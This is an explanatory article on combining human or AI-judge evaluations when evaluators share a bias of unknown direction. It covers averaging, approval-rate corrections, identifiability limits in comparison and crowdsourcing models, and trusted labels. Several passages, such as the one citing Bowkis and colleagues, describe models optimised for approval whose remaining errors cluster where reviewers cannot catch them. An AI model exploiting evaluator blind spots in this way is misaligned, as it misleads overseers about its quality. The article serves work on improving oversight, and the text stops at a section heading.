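# Combining human evaluations when the direction of their bias is unknown

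## Why more evaluators do not remove a shared bias

Developers of AI systems use human judgments to train models on which outputs people want and to decide whether an output, or a whole system, is good enough to use. In both cases several people usually judge, and someone has to choose an aggregation rule, which turns their evaluations into one score or decision. The familiar rules, the average and the majority vote, work by letting different people's mistakes cancel. Mistakes that most evaluators make in the same direction do not cancel, however many evaluators there are. The problem is worse when nobody knows the direction, because a correction with the wrong sign adds to the error.

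Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, paid online workers to judge whether a household robot should carry out or refuse tasks from SafeAgentBench. Three people judged each task, and the most common answer became the panel's answer. SafeAgentBench comes with an answer key, so the researchers could score the panels. On detailed plans that were unsafe, panels working without AI help were right 89.7% of the time, so they approved about one unsafe plan in ten. A developer using the same panel on new plans would have no answer key to check which approvals were wrong.

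The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists this situation among its research priorities as "systematic human error". *Cognitive Science*, part of AISI's research agenda, assumes that each output has a quality that somebody could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. It also assumes that the raters have less expertise in the task than the model that produced the outputs, and that their ratings are used to train that model.

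The first assumption is needed to define "bias", because a judgment can be in error only if there is something for it to be wrong about. If two evaluators want different things from a robot, neither is biased in this sense. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists "plural and contested values" separately from biased, context-sensitive judgment among its five bottlenecks in human supervision. The assumption about expertise explains why the evaluators cannot solve the problem by looking more carefully. In AISI's example, a person may read code without being able to tell whether it will run.

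### Two kinds of evaluation

An evaluator may approve or reject a single output, as on the robot panel, give it a score, or pick the better of two outputs. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe these pairwise comparisons as the common form of feedback for language models. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model to predict which output people prefer, then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

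When a person scores or approves outputs, their bias can be lenient or strict, placing outputs above or below their true quality. In a comparison, general leniency has no effect because it applies to both outputs, but the evaluator can still be biased for or against some feature. If most evaluators favour the longer of two answers regardless of content, the reward model learns to favour length too, and with more comparisons it only learns that preference more precisely.

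### What averaging removes

Write q for the true quality of an output and xᵢ for the score that evaluator i gives it. The score has four parts:

xᵢ = q + b + dᵢ + eᵢ

The last term, eᵢ, is noise, which varies from judgment to judgment, as when someone misreads a line or loses concentration. Individual bias, dᵢ, is a tendency to score too high or too low that is particular to one evaluator or a minority, such as the strictness of one marker on a panel. The shared bias, b, is the error that most evaluators make in the same direction, positive when they are lenient and negative when they are strict. Noise and individual biases average out over a large and varied panel (any part of the individual biases that did not would belong in b), so the average of many scores approaches q + b rather than q.

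Suppose that evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point around their average, and that the shared bias, b, is 0.3 points. The standard error, which measures how far a panel's average typically falls from the average of an endless supply of similar evaluators, is 1/√n for n evaluators. It falls from 0.1 with 100 evaluators to 0.01 with 10,000, but the bias stays at 0.3. Counting both sources of error, the typical distance from the truth is √(1/n + b²), which is 1.04 points for one evaluator, 0.316 for 100 and 0.300 for 10,000. The first 100 evaluators therefore provide nearly all the possible improvement, and the next 9,900 reduce the typical error by less than 0.02 points.

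Adding evaluators also creates false confidence, because the confidence interval narrows around the biased average. If the true quality is 7, the scores centre on 7.3. Ten evaluators would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.7 to 7.9, which contains the true value. A hundred would give 7.1 to 7.5, and ten thousand 7.28 to 7.32, both of which exclude it.

A shared bias cannot be detected from the scores alone. An average of 7.3 is equally consistent with a true quality of 7 and lenient evaluators, or a true quality of 7.6 and strict ones. Comparisons have a similar limitation. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training models with biased annotators, preference data determine the annotators' biases only up to a common offset.

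### Where evaluators err together

There are good reasons to think that people share many of their errors, which makes shared bias a practical concern. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that psychologists have spent decades documenting distortions that people have in common. Anchoring pulls numerical estimates towards a starting figure, and an irrelevant third option can shift the choice between two others. They hold that the same distortions contaminate the feedback used to train AI systems, but add that researchers have rarely applied this literature to the evaluation of open-ended text.

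Expertise does not reliably protect evaluators from a shared bias. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without evidence that it existed. Polling more physicists would have given the same answer. It took Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887, and then special relativity, to change their minds.

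AI models used as evaluators can also err together. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) reports that when language models classified online replies, they agreed more with each other than with the human annotations. About a fifth of the replies were easy, and the models classified them consistently. The excess agreement was in the other four fifths, where a majority vote among the models would reproduce their shared deviation from the human annotations.

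Shi and colleagues report accuracy for both single human raters and panels of three, which allows a rough check for human panels. Pooling raised accuracy from 60.2% to 71.0% on questions about cultural knowledge and from 71.2% to 80.4% on factual look-up questions. It made almost no difference on spotting deception in an AI system's messages (45.8% to 46.9%) or on a set about bias and fairness (37.9% for both), though that set had only 58 items.

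The robot tasks fall in between. Single raters were right 82.9% of the time and panels 84.7%. If each rater had erred independently, with the same chance of error on every task, a majority of three would have been right about 92% of the time. Panels fell about seven points short of that because raters made errors on the same tasks.

The comparison shows how far calculations that assume independent votes can overstate the value of a second and third opinion, but it does not prove that the raters lean in one direction. They may have erred on the same hard tasks, approving some unsafe ones and refusing some safe ones, and the two kinds of mistake could partly offset each other in the overall approval rate. Only 11 people supplied the unassisted ratings for this set, so the habits of a few individuals strongly affect the results.

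Adding evaluators helps when their errors are mostly noise. Shi and colleagues discovered this by accident. Older ratings left in their data had given the unassisted panels 7.26 responses per question on the factual look-up set, against about 3.15 for the AI-assisted panels. The unassisted panels looked better simply because they had more voters, so the researchers had to remove the old ratings.

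### From true quality to the approval rate

When evaluators approve or reject outputs, a single number b no longer describes the bias. An evaluator can reject a good output, which lowers the approval rate, or approve a bad one, which raises it. Let h be the hit rate (sensitivity), the share of good outputs that the panel judges good, and let r be the correct-rejection rate (specificity), the share of bad outputs that it judges bad. Let t be the true share of good outputs.

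Good outputs make up a fraction t of everything the panel sees, and it approves a fraction h of them. Bad outputs make up 1 − t, and the panel wrongly approves a fraction 1 − r of those. The approval rate p that it reports is the sum:

p = h × t + (1 − r)(1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives p = (h + r − 1)t + (1 − r), a straight line, and solving for t gives

t = (p + r − 1)/(h + r − 1)

This inverse is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two authors who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, brought it to AI judges, and their running example has h = 0.9 and r = 0.7. Such a panel recognises most good outputs and passes three bad ones in ten, so it looks lenient. Whether its approval rate comes out too high depends on what it has in front of it:

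| True share good (t) | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs rejected | Reported approval rate (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

The middle columns give shares of all outputs, and the reported rate is the true share of good outputs plus the first of these columns minus the second. When half the outputs are good, the panel wrongly approves more outputs than it wrongly rejects, and it reports 0.60. When nine in ten are good, there are few bad outputs to approve by mistake, so wrongful rejections outnumber wrongful approvals and the panel reports 0.84. The two errors cancel when (1 − r)(1 − t) = (1 − h)t, which gives t = (1 − r)/(2 − h − r), here 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it, even though the evaluators' h and r stay the same.

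Measuring the bias once and subtracting it from every later result can make the estimates worse, because the bias changes with t. Suppose a developer finds that the panel overstates quality by 0.10 on an early model with t = 0.50, and subtracts 0.10 from every later result. When the model has improved to t = 0.90, the panel reports 0.84 and the developer records 0.74, so the correction increases the error from 0.06 to 0.16. The raw approval rates also understate progress, rising by only 0.24 for a true gain of 0.40, because the slope of the line is h + r − 1 = 0.6.

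The two rates can also change with how evaluators work. Shi and colleagues gave some of their robot panels AI assistance. Some of these panels saw a few candidate answers with reasons, and others saw the task broken into smaller questions, many with suggested answers. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans was 81.2% and 84.9% respectively, compared with 89.7% for unassisted panels, while accuracy on safe plans rose. So r fell and h rose, meaning that assisted panels approved both kinds of plan more often. The records do not show that the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change.

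### More votes and more outputs

There are two ways to scale up an approval process, and they affect h and r differently. The first is to assign more evaluators to each output. Suppose each evaluator approves 30% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent and equally likely on every bad output, a majority of three approves 21.6% of bad outputs, and a majority of a very large panel approves almost none. If they all approve the same 30%, perhaps the outputs written in the most confident tone, a majority of a thousand still approves 30%. Each evaluator's correct-rejection rate is 0.7 in both cases, so that rate alone cannot distinguish them.

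The other way is to have the same panel judge more outputs. This measures p more precisely but doesn't change h or r. Lee and colleagues simulated an AI judge with h = 0.9 and r = 0.7 on 1,000 outputs, 10,000 times for each of 21 values of t. Confidence intervals built on the raw approval rate almost never contained the true share, except at a few values of t. Intervals built on the inverse formula contained it about 95% of the time, with h and r estimated from 200 outputs that also had a trusted label (a more expensive judgment treated as the truth). The number of trusted labels limits how narrow these intervals can be. Even with unlimited AI-judged outputs and a raw approval rate of 0.3, an interval narrower than 0.1 required about 200 trusted labels when the researchers split them equally between good and bad outputs.

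The next test used real data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates were inaccurate for all six models tested. Estimating h and r from a tenth of the human votes brought the average bias close to zero, but the resulting intervals were wide, with widths of 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the seven AI judges tested on this data was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the same human labels to measure the win rate directly.

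The formula works only if h + r is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the panel approves good and bad outputs at the same rate, so p does not depend on t and the denominator is zero. Just above 1, small errors in p cause large errors in t. The rates h and r must also be the same on the new outputs as on the ones used to estimate them, though t may differ. This condition is hard to meet in training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers optimise a model for human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, r would fall during training, and a value measured at the start would overstate it.

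Lee and colleagues could treat human votes as the truth for an AI judge, which is reasonable when the judge stands in for those voters. A human panel needs trusted labels from a source better than the panel, such as an expert with more time or a test that runs the code. Such labels are hard to get when the model is better at the task than the people judging it.

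## Finding out which way evaluators lean

A developer usually has far more ordinary ratings than trusted labels, but the ratings alone generally don't show which way the evaluators lean. A statistical model can estimate the sign and size of the bias from the ratings, but both estimates depend on an assumption built into the model. To learn the direction, the developer needs outside information, such as trusted labels, or has to make outputs that differ in only one respect and compare how evaluators rate them.

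### Quality and taste in comparisons

The standard model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a quality θ, and the probability that an evaluator prefers item 1 to item 2 depends only on the difference between their qualities:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two items of equal quality each win half the time. A one-point advantage wins 73% of comparisons, and a two-point advantage 88%.

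Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study what happens when a developer adds bias to this model, which is the natural way to try to remove it. The probability becomes

σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ)

Here x records a feature of each item, for example 1 if an answer has elaborate wording and 0 if it is terse. The bias coefficient c is positive if evaluators favour the feature and negative if they dislike it. The last term, κ, is a preference for whichever item comes first.

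Now choose any number d, add d × x to the quality of every item, and subtract d from the bias coefficient. The expression inside σ becomes

(θ₁ + d x₁) − (θ₂ + d x₂) + (c − d)(x₁ − x₂) + κ

The qualities contribute an extra d(x₁ − x₂) and the bias term loses the same amount, so the total doesn't change, and neither does the probability of any comparison. Any set of comparisons, however large, is therefore equally likely under the old and new values, and since d can be any number, so can c.

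This includes numbers of the opposite sign. Suppose evaluators prefer an elaborate answer to a terse one 62% of the time, which corresponds to 0.5 inside σ (leaving κ aside). If the terse answer has a quality of 2, each of these explanations fits:

| Quality of the elaborate answer | Bias coefficient (c) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.5 | A worse answer, and evaluators biased towards elaboration |
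| 2.5 | 0 | A slightly better answer, and no bias |
| 4.0 | −1.5 | A much better answer, and evaluators biased against elaboration |

More comparisons would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the three explanations. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from four AI judges. They fixed c at a range of values, let the qualities adjust to each one, and measured how much worse the model fit the verdicts. The fit was never any worse, to four decimal places. The largest sets had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest, but provided no more information about c.

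Comparisons determine each item's apparent quality, θ + cx, up to a constant. They also determine κ if evaluators see the same two answers in both orders, because the answers' qualities cannot explain a preference that changes with the order.

The mathematics is old, as the researchers say themselves, and would not surprise a specialist in psychological measurement. Their complaint is that people who work with AI judges report "debiased" scores as if the data had supplied the correction. Statistical software will return a value for c, but it gets that value from the prior, the model's starting assumption about which values are plausible. Among all the combinations that fit equally well, the prior selects one. If φ is apparent quality and N the number of items, the selected value is

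ĉ = λN Cov(φ, x) / (λN Var(x) + 1/τ²)

where λ and 1/τ² set how strongly the prior pulls the qualities and the bias coefficient towards zero. Take 30 answers, half of them elaborate, and suppose the elaborate ones have an apparent quality one point higher on average. The covariance and the variance are then both 0.25. With the settings that the researchers used, λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, the formula gives 7.5/7.6, or 0.99. The model puts almost the whole point down to bias, and it would do the same if the elaborate answers really were a point better. It has assumed that quality and elaboration are unrelated, and its corrected scores are right only when that is true.

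### The label swap in approvals

The usual model for approvals and rejections comes from Dawid and Skene, who developed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the workhorse of the field. In the model, each output has a hidden true label, and each evaluator has a table giving the probability of every answer for every true label. When the only answers are "good" and "bad", the table reduces to the evaluator's rates of approving good outputs and rejecting bad ones. The model also assumes that, among outputs with the same true label, evaluators make errors independently of one another.

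Suppose that 70% of outputs are good and that every evaluator is right 80% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike. Each evaluator approves 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of outputs. If the labels are reversed, so that only 30% of outputs are good and every evaluator is right 20% of the time, the approval rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7, which is again 62%. In both cases, three evaluators all approve an output 36% of the time, and any two agree 68% of the time. Every other pattern of votes also has the same probability in both cases, so one cannot tell from the votes whether the panel is usually right or usually wrong.

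An assumption about competence settles which way evaluators lean. Ibrahim and colleagues recover the evaluators' tables only up to a reordering of the labels, so their method relies on some evaluators being reasonably trained, meaning that they give each answer more often when it is correct than when it isn't. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, makes the stronger assumption that everyone coding political texts is right more than half the time on every category. He points out that the data can't be used to test this assumption, though they can be used to test whether coders usually agree.

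The assumption is mild for most panels, because people would have to misunderstand something consistently to be wrong four times in five. But it can fail on difficult material, such as the deception questions that Shi and colleagues' single raters got wrong more than half the time.

The assumption that evaluators err independently matters more for shared bias. If it holds, the pattern of disagreement can reveal leniency even when every evaluator is lenient, because different evaluators will approve different bad outputs. But suppose half of all outputs are bad and every evaluator approves the same 30% of the bad ones while making no other mistakes. The evaluators never disagree, so the model will estimate that 65% of outputs are good and that the panel is perfect. Assuming that the evaluators are competent doesn't help, because each of them is already right on 85% of the outputs.

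According to Nakamura, independence requires errors to come from slips and inattention rather than from the content of the text. In his example about immigration speeches in the US Congress, the researchers' rule might count a speech as favourable if any part of it values immigrants or supports looser restrictions, while the coders count it only if it does both. The coders would then make the same errors on the same speeches. He traces most such failures to vague instructions, which coders fill in with their own reasoning.

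The Dawid-Skene model can still be useful. One of Ibrahim and colleagues' methods had a lower error rate than a majority vote on each of five sets of labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The smallest improvement was from 17.9% to 15.5%, and the largest was from 26.9% to 14.6%. A majority vote counts every worker equally, whereas the model can give more weight to reliable workers and allow for each worker's biases. But it has no comparable way to detect a mistake that nearly all workers make on the same outputs.

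### Behaviour, preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of what evaluators do would not settle which way they lean. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to divide this behaviour, π, into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

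Any observed behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour regardless of what the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any preference, or even determine the sign of the reward function. Let −p be the planner that produces, for any reward, the behaviour p would produce for the opposite reward. Then −p applied to −R gives exactly the same behaviour as p applied to R. For example, an evaluator who always picks the longer answer may like long answers and choose well, or may like short answers and choose wrongly every time.

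Nobody would believe the second explanation, but a preference for simpler explanations does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, for instance that the person wants nothing and acts this way anyway, or that every action is exactly what the person wanted. A sensible account has to be longer because it must record how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

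This last step is weaker than the others. It is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and the results about simplicity hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, a definition that leaves a constant to intuition. Reversing the signs is enough to show that behaviour fits both explanations, without the conjecture or the simplicity results.

People do judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which preferences and choices are reasonable that people could not have learned from observation alone. A developer who uses trusted labels makes an assumption of this kind by deciding that a quick rating is wrong when it conflicts with a specialist's careful verdict or the result of running the code. The developer can then measure the direction of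 the bias.

### Showing the same content in two versions

If evaluators may be biased towards or against a known feature, the developer can find the direction of the bias without trusted labels by controlling what evaluators see. Xu and colleagues wrote each answer in two versions. One listed six statements about the Moon, and the other added an authoritative-sounding but uninformative clause after each statement. Because the two versions contain the same facts, the developer can assign them the same quality θ. When an evaluator compares them, θ cancels and the expression inside σ reduces to c + κ if the elaborate version comes first, or κ − c if it comes second.

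For example, suppose evaluators choose the elaborate version 70% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The inverse of σ turns 70% into 0.85, so c + κ = 0.85. When the terse version comes first, evaluators choose it 40% of the time, so κ − c = −0.41. Solving the two equations gives c = 0.63 and κ = 0.22. Both are positive, so the evaluators lean towards elaboration and, less strongly, towards whichever version they see first.

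The researchers then analysed the same verdicts in two ways. When they gave each version a quality of its own, the data contained no information about c. When they made the two versions share a quality, the data did contain information, and it grew with the number of answers. They measured it as the change in log-likelihood, in units called nats, as c moved up to one point either side of the best estimate:

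| Answers, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quality for each version | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Shared quality | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

Since the verdicts are identical in both rows, all the information in the lower row depends on the claim that the two versions are equally good. That claim is safe when the added clauses are empty, but it would be doubtful if the longer version explained a difficult step, because evaluators might then be right to prefer it. The analyst can also weaken the estimate by assuming too strongly that all qualities are close to zero. With 40 answers, a mild assumption of this kind moved c by an average of 0.09 from the value implied by the data alone, and a strong one moved it by an average of 0.66.

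The exact form of the feature also matters. In a separate test with content held equal, GPT-4o-mini preferred elaborate answers and formatted text in every pair, but it marked answers down when the extra length was obvious filler. The direction of the length bias a developer found would therefore have depended on whether the longer test answers were padded or confidently elaborated.

The design would suit human evaluators with one change. A person who sees both versions side by side may notice that they say the same thing and deliberately ignore the wording. The developer can instead randomly assign each person to compare either the terse or the elaborate version with the same third answer, so that nobody sees the same content twice. If the terse version wins 50% of the time and the elaborate one 65%, then c is again about 0.6.

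Paired versions test only the features that somebody thought of and could vary without changing the quality. They also cannot detect general leniency, which cancels out in any comparison.

### Correcting fifteen AI judges on an assumption

If the developer has neither paired versions nor trusted labels, the remaining option is to correct the scores by assuming that quality and the feature are unrelated. Xu and colleagues tested this with fifteen AI judges on answers of known quality. Each answer contained six statements from a bank of 12 true and 12 false statements about the Moon, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Each set contained 30 answers, exactly five of them entirely correct. The researchers chose which answers to elaborate without regard to quality, so the assumption held by design.

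Every AI judge compared every pair in both orders, making 870 verdicts per set. The measure of success was recall, the share of the five correct answers that appeared in the top five of the resulting ranking.

| AI judge | Sets of answers | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
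| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven others | 1 to 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for five inexpensive models. Without it, extra comparisons didn't help, because the ranking settled on the wrong five answers. Seven of the more capable models ranked perfectly with or without the correction, though the researchers had only one set each for two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Haiku slightly preferred terse answers, and the correction made its ranking a little worse.

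The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Only Llama and Qwen had enough sets for a test on a single model to reach statistical significance, and both did. The other models had three or five sets, too few to reach significance whatever the result. The average gain across the five models is 0.24, which is significant when the models are treated as the sample. A much simpler method, removing the part of each score that length predicts, did equally well, with recall of 0.85 for both. Showing each pair in both orders and taking a majority vote left recall unchanged at 0.61, because this addresses only the preference for a position.

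The correction also does harm when there is no bias to correct. It reduced recall from 0.86 to 0.79 on a simulated judge without any bias. The model was estimating a coefficient whose true value was zero, so each error in the estimate moved some answers up the ranking and others down.

Losses are larger when the feature really is correlated with quality. In further simulations, the researchers increased this correlation, and correcting helped steadily less until it began to do harm. This happened at a correlation of 0.22 when the bias was weak and 0.60 when it was strong, and the point also varied with the number of items. The researchers warn against using any of these values as a threshold for a new task. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to have higher scores, and correcting for length reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43.

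To decide whether to correct for the bias, a developer would therefore need to know how strongly quality and the feature are correlated, and they cannot learn that from the comparisons either.

### Checking the direction with trusted labels

Comparing evaluations with trusted labels can show which way evaluators lean, often with very simple arithmetic. LLMBar is a collection of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer, and Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge all 419 pairs. In the part of the collection where the worse answer is designed to be attractive, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, but the longer answer was better only 13% of the time, so the bias was toward longer answers. For ordinary pairs, the figures were 55% and 56%, so there was nothing to correct.

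The researchers used the human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting, then tested it on held-out pairs. The AI judge's agreement with the human labels rose from 58% to 86% on pairs with attractive wrong answers and fell from 94% to 93% on ordinary pairs. The judge needed a large correction on one kind of material and none on the other, so a direction of bias measured on one task may not hold for the next.

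With only a few trusted labels, a developer can ask the easier question of whether a proposed correction helps. Xu and colleagues propose a "gate" that applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested it on 60 sets of answers with five AI judges. For each set, they drew 100 fresh samples of trusted labels at each sample size, giving 6,000 decisions per size. Elaboration was irrelevant to quality in some sets, but in others it was a sign of quality, so correcting for it would do harm.

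| Trusted labels | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful corrections applied, out of 6,000 decisions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful corrections applied | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Recall where correction was useful | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

With ten or more labels, the gate never applied a harmful correction. But the 6,000 decisions came from only 60 independent sets, so the result is compatible with harm in up to 6% of sets. The gate was also so cautious that with ten labels it skipped about two thirds of the useful corrections. Even with 40 labels, its recall was 0.76, while correcting every time would have achieved 0.85 on those sets.

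The algebra in this work also applies to human evaluators, because it depends on the form of the model and not on who supplies the comparisons. A thousand people comparing fixed answers would leave the same ambiguity as an AI judge. The gains, the 6% bound and the turning points do not carry over, because they come from particular AI models, a particular set of statements about the Moon, and simulations. Human evaluators also vary among themselves much more than repeated calls to one model, so c would describe the average taste of a panel. Few people could supply the data, since the 870 comparisons for a single set would take one person more than seven hours at 30 seconds each.

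### How many trusted labels fix the sign

When evaluators give scores, the calculation is straightforward. Take a random sample of n outputs, obtain a trusted score for each, and subtract it from the ordinary score. The average of these differences estimates the shared bias, b. If the differences have a spread (standard deviation) of s, the average has a standard error of s/√n, and the probability that it has the right sign is approximately

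Φ(|b|√n / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a bias of 0.2 and a spread of 1, 25 labels give Φ(1), so the sign is right 84% of the time. A hundred labels give Φ(2), or 98%. Other cases follow from the same formula, with the spread still at 1:

| Trusted labels | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.2 | Bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 74% | 94% |
| 25 | 69% | 84% | 99% |
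| 100 | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 400 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of labels needed for the same confidence. Reaching 95% confidence with a bias of 0.2 takes (1.645/0.2)², or 68 labels. A developer can lower that number by reducing the spread, for instance by averaging several people's scores for each sampled output. Averaging reduces noise in the ordinary scores, but it doesn't reduce the spread that comes from noise in the trusted labels or from variation in the bias between outputs.

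A set of labels can show the direction of the bias without giving a precise estimate of its size. With 100 labels and an estimated bias of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.4. The developer can be fairly sure that the evaluators are lenient but still have little idea whether to subtract a tenth of a point or a third.

How the developer chooses the sample also matters. Labelling only the outputs that look doubtful can miss shared errors, which may be among the outputs that look fine. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studied sampling with AI models that answered multiple-choice questions and reported how confident they were. The confidence figures were unreliable as probabilities but useful for dividing answers into groups, provided that the researchers sampled at random within each group and weighted the groups by size.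 In simulated checks of GPT-5.5's answers with 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers. It was 4.6 points when every group received the same number of labels, because too few went to the large groups.

For approvals, a single average error isn't enough, because it changes with the share of good outputs. The developer needs trusted labels on both good and bad outputs, which can be expensive when one kind is rare.

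If the aim is only to learn how good the outputs are, it may be better to use the trusted labels to measure that directly. Choi and colleagues compared this with using the labels to measure an AI judge's error rates, for 56 combinations of a judge and a model under test, on a set of difficult text questions. Measuring the judge's error rates needed fewer human labels in only six combinations, and in none on a second set of questions with images. This matches what Lee and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena.

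An AI judge can be accurate and still not be worth calibrating. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. About 80% of the answers were correct, so an AI judge could score well by accepting nearly all of them. Human evaluators are different because their ratings may be needed for training anyway, and then the direction of their bias matters even if finding it saves no labels.

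### When the trusted labels share the bias

All these calculations treat the trusted labels as the truth. But specialists can be biased too, and the developer then measures the difference between the two biases. Suppose ordinary evaluators score outputs 0.3 points too high and specialists score them 0.5 points too high. The average difference will be −0.2, which makes the evaluators look strict. With 100 labels and a spread of 1, the developer will reach this wrong conclusion 98% of the time. More labels would make it even more likely, and a correction based on it would raise scores that are already too high.

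The same thing can happen with approvals. Choi and colleagues apply the approval-rate formula to the people who supply the trusted labels. Labellers with a hit rate of 0.95 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.90 would overstate quality by 2.5 percentage points when half the outputs are good, and understate it by 3.5 points when 90% are good. These errors are small, but a developer looking for a bias of similar size could easily get the sign wrong.

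A gate that tests whether to correct a judge's bias can also leave that bias in place if the reference labels share it. Xu and colleagues found that correcting an AI judge for length reduced its recall from 0.58 to 0.52 on Nectar, a collection in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt. They note that GPT-4 rewards detail. If it ranked long answers too high, the correction may have moved the judge's scores closer to true quality but further from GPT-4's ranking. The human scores in SummEval raise a similar doubt, since raters may have preferred longer summaries for their quality or only for their length.

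There is direct evidence that human reference labels can err in a common direction. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries that researchers use to test whether AI systems invent facts. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. They suspected that annotators, who gave each summary a single verdict, were passing summaries that were mostly right. They had five AI judges score each sentence, then compared the human verdicts with the average of those scores and with the result of applying the strict definition. In two collections, the human verdicts followed the average more closely for all five judges. In the other two, they did so for three of the five.

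The next step was to look for summaries that people had marked faithful but in which all five AI judges had flagged a sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries marked faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator checked 78 flagged sentences against the source documents and found 61 unsupported. The sample is small and contains only summaries that people had approved, so it could not reveal cases where people had wrongly rejected a sound summary. It is good evidence that the original annotators let some errors through, but weaker evidence that they were too lenient overall.

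Choi and colleagues recommend repeated annotation, resolving disagreements, and expert review. They point out that one imperfect label per output is not enough to determine the true share of good outputs when the labellers' reliability is unknown. But repeating annotations, like adding evaluators, doesn't correct a mistake that all the labellers make.

Changing the task can do more. Breaking a summary into sentences forces the labeller to find support for each one, which makes it harder to approve the whole on a general impression. Even a sentence can be too large a unit. Zhang and colleagues checked some that people had marked faithful and found unsupported claims in them. Precise written rules help because, according to Nakamura, labellers improvise when the rules don't cover a case. He also describes a way to test for content-dependent errors using a small number of labels that the researchers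 produce themselves, although this means trusting the researchers' labels instead.

The best protection is a source of truth that does not depend on anyone's impression of the output. Running a program shows whether it works, however persuasive its comments are. The statements about the Moon are another example, because Xu and colleagues knew how many were false before any evaluator saw them. A developer can similarly test human evaluators by inserting known errors into good outputs and counting how many the evaluators miss. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model produces, especially if training has the effect that Bowkis and colleagues expect. The test would then overstate the panel's correct-rejection rate.

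Where no such source exists, a developer can at least collect trusted labels from two sources that would err for different reasons, such as specialists who read slowly and non-specialists who check each claim against a reference work. If both sources show the ordinary evaluators leaning the same way, that direction is more credible than if only one source had shown it. If they disagree, the direction is still unknown, and more labels of the same two kinds will not settle it.

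## Testing whether the unknown bias could change the decision

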